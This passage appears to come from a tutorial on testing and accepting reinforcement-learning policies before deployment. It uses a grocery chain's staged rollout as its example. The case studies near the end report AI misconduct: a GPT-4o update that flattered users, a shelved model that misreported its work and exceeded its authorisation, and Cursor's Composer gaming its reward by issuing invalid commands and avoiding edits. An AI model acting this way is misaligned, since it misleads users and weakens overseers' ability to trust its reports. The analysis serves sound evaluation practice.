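The validation is also weak. In 80 simulated experiments, launch decisions based on PROXIMA's best metrics matched those based on the long-term outcome about 98% of the time. But launching was the right decision by the long-term outcome in 79 of the 80 experiments, and by the metrics in all 80, so always launching would have done exactly as well. The 50 advertising experiments were random slices of a single trial, so their true effects should be almost identical, which means the correlations between measured effects are mostly shared noise.

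If the company can measure the north star during the experiment, it can use both metrics. Chou takes a weighted average of the effects on the proxy and the north star, choosing the weights that maximise the expected gain from launching the changes that pass. For the Netflix experiments, where the proxy was clicks and the north star was plays, the best weight on clicks was 100% with fewer than about two million people per group, 52% with five million and about 10% with 25 million.

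Larger experiments should rely less on the proxy. A change with no effect on the business measure usually still has some effect on the proxy, and a large enough experiment will detect it. With true effects correlated at 0.8 and the noise levels from Chou's simulations, such a change would pass a test on the proxy alone 28% of the time with 1,000 people per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. Blending the two measures reduces this error but doesn't hold it to 5%. Blending suits a company that runs many experiments and cares about the total gain, but an acceptance test for one policy still needs the business measure.

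### What past experiments cannot show about a trained policy

All these methods rely on the next change resembling the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues treat every experiment's true effects as draws from one distribution, and warn that the method may not suit settings that change a lot. In ordinary product work, people propose the changes, most are modest, and few aim at the proxy alone. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, searches a huge number of behaviours for whatever raises its reward.

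Suppose the chain has run 40 experiments whose effects average zero. In 38 of them, which changed stock levels, profit rose by £1 for every £1 of added reward. In the other two, which changed how often stores receive deliveries, profit fell by £1 for every £1 of added reward. If the effects have the same spread in both groups, the correlation across all 40 is (38 − 2)/40, or 0.9, and the fitted line predicts 90p of profit for each £1 of reward. If reward is easier to raise by changing deliveries, and a policy adds £100 a day that way, profit would fall by £100 a day, while the line predicts a gain of £90.

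More experiments of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. Live tests of earlier trained policies are more relevant because those policies were also optimized for reward, but a new policy may increase reward in a way that they did not. The chain can use a proxy metric to stop a trial early when something goes wrong, but it needs to measure profit under the new policy before passing it.

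### A live test in four stages

The chain puts more stores at risk only after the policy has passed the previous stage. It writes down all the rules in advance.

| Stage | Arrangement | Pass | Stop or roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen, four weeks | The policy computes orders for all 120 stores, but the depot fills the incumbent's | At most 3 of 3,360 nightly orders late | Any impossible order: fix the fault and restart the four weeks |
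| Small rollout, four weeks | The policy orders for six stores | No severe shortage | One severe shortage |
| Randomised comparison, one quarter | 60 stores on each policy, assigned at random | Lower limit on the profit gain above £0 | Three severe shortages in the policy's 60 stores |
| Long-term holdout, one year | 108 stores use the policy and 12 randomly chosen ones stay on the incumbent | Lower limit on the year's profit gain above £0 | Profit significantly below the holdout's in any quarter |

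Running the policy without placing its orders tests the integration, such as whether the data arrive on time and in the right units. It can't show what those orders would lead to. If the policy orders ten cases of milk and the incumbent orders none, the milk never arrives, so the shelf is empty the next night and the policy orders again. The test also covers only the situations that the incumbent creates.

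The small rollout can reveal severe shortages but cannot rule them out. Six stores for four weeks amount to about 1.8 store-quarters. At the permitted rate of 1% per store-quarter, the chance of a severe shortage during the rollout is less than 2%, so a single one is a good reason to stop. But a policy that causes them in 30% of store-quarters would still produce none during the rollout about half the time.

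In the randomised comparison, a policy with a severe-shortage rate of exactly 1% would reach three severe shortages about 2% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would do so about 94% of the time. The chain can check this count every day without raising the false-alarm rate, because the count never goes down. Checking profit every day would raise the false-alarm rate, so the chain tests profit once, at the end of the quarter.

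The two groups can also affect each other. If stores on the new policy take the last cases of a product from the depot, stores on the incumbent run short, which makes the new policy look better than it is. The chain therefore reserves half of any scarce product for each group. It also keeps every store in its assigned group even if the manager overrides the orders, because otherwise the stores where the policy did worst might be the first to drop out.

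The long-term holdout is meant to detect effects that take more than one quarter to appear, such as customers drifting away. Over a whole year, the profit gain has a standard error of about £1,930 a quarter, assuming noise is independent between quarters. If the policy is worth £5,800 a quarter, keeping it from 12 stores costs the chain about £280,000 over the year, which the chain accepts because it has no other way to see whether the gain lasts. It tests each quarter at the 1.25% level to limit the chance of a false rollback over four quarters to 5%.

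The chain also has to be able to roll back, so it keeps the incumbent computing orders every night and can switch any store back to it by morning.

### The grocery chain's decision

The policy passed the first two stages. In the randomised comparison, its stores had one severe shortage and earned £6,300 more per store than the other stores. The table gives the results for all the criteria. The first six rows come from the simulator, and amounts in those rows are per store per day.

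| Criterion | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | Rise between −£20 and £20 | Limits of −£0.69 and £16.69 | Pass |
| Gain | Lower limit above £30 | Average £100, lower limit £78 | Pass |
| Repeatability | Ten successful training runs of ten | Ten | Pass |
| Poor quarters | Lower limit above −£200 | −£120 | Pass |
| Severe shortages | At most 3 in 900 store-quarters | 2 | Pass |
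| Changed conditions | Lower limit above £0 for every change | £38 or more for single changes; average of −£100 for late deliveries with high demand | Fail, then pass as amended |
| Profit | Lower limit above £0 per store per quarter | £2,450 | Pass |

The policy failed under changed conditions before the live test. The written consequence was retraining, but that would have cost more than it saved, so the chain chose to hand control to the incumbent whenever deliveries were late and demand was high. It amended the criterion to accept a loss of up to £20 a day in those conditions. On 900 new simulated store-quarters, the combined system lost £4 a day on average, with a lower limit of −£11.

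The chain kept the original failure in its record alongside the amendment. The average gain in reward rose to £101 a day. Subtracting £30 for running costs and £7 for unpacking wages leaves £64, which the chain used to plan the live trial.

The chain deploys the combined system in 108 stores and begins the holdout. The live result is consistent with the simulator's prediction of £5,800, but the two-sided 95% interval, about £1,700 to £10,900, is too wide to confirm it. The chain can claim that the system makes money, and after a year it will know more precisely how much.

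### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a review with several of the stages above. Automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no automated evaluation measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update.

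The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied on ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their usage patterns. The training and the test therefore shared a weakness, because people often approve of answers that agree with them. A larger A/B test would probably have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

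The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. A rollback can therefore be slow enough to need a faster temporary fix as well. OpenAI now treats problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the evidence is only qualitative. This closes the gap that let the update launch. It also lets people veto a launch on their own judgement, so the company should record beforehand who may do so and on what grounds.

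### A release that internal tests stopped

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, including in its accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to safety standards.

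According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. The article says OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised action. A reward for finished tasks could plausibly encourage both.

These accounts give no failure rates or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the thresholds beforehand. The case does show a company accepting a major setback after a failed test. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. That training will produce a new policy, which will need the full set of tests.

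### A policy that changes every few hours

Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on its users' reactions as well as on simulated tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, turns their responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs automated evaluations to check for regressions and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good.

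In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals. The first two measures track the same kind of user reaction that the reward is based on, so they are weaker evidence of business gains than subscriptions or retention would be.

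Cursor trained its model on real users, which removes the gap between simulation and deployment, but the model still found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty. Cursor now counts those examples as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

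The second exploit could also mislead anyone who watches only the share of edits that persist. Suppose a model attempts 100 edits and users keep 80. If the model skips the 20 riskiest edits, eight of which users would have kept, the share rises from 80% to 90% (72 of 80) while users get fewer useful edits. Tracking the number of kept edits per request would reveal the loss.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, and that optimizing a reward that truly captures what users want must produce a better model. The second point is true by definition, but both exploits arose because the reward did not capture what users want. Cursor also cannot run a long A/B test on a checkpoint that it may replace the same day. It could instead keep a random group of users on a frozen checkpoint for several months and compare their retention with everyone else's. That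 would test the training process as a whole and reveal small losses that pass each regression check but add up over hundreds of updates.

### When to test again

An acceptance decision covers one policy, in one software system, under a stated range of conditions. The grocery chain lists the events after which the decision no longer applies.

| Event | What the chain tests again |
|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining with the same reward | Every simulator criterion for the new policy, then the small rollout; the holdout stores continue to measure profit |
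| A change to the reward or the training method | Everything, including repeatability and the randomised comparison |
| New software for stock records or orders | Running unseen, gain and changed conditions |
| A new type of store, or average delays above two days | Gain, poor quarters and severe shortages in the new conditions |
| An improved incumbent | Gain over the new incumbent |
| A newly discovered exploit, or too many severe shortages | The incumbent takes over; everything, plus a new test for the fault |
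| A holdout result below the pass mark | The agreement between reward and profit, before any further training |

Retraining every quarter leaves too little test data. Each policy must be tested on situations that no earlier decision has used, but 120 stores produce only 120 new store-quarters each quarter. If each is simulated once, the measured gain would have a standard error of £37, so a policy with a true gain of £100 would pass the £30 criterion only about 60% of the time.

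Simulating each new store-quarter eight times with different customers reduces the standard error, because much of the variation comes from chance within the quarter. With the variances from the consistency tests, 57,600 between starting states and 102,400 within them, the standard error falls to √((57,600 + 102,400/8)/120), or £24, and the chance of passing rises to about 89%. All 120 store-quarters come from one season, so a pass on summer data is weak evidence of how the policy would perform at Christmas. The chain therefore also runs each retrained policy on older store-quarters from the other seasons. It uses those results only to check for obvious failures, because that data has already informed earlier decisions.
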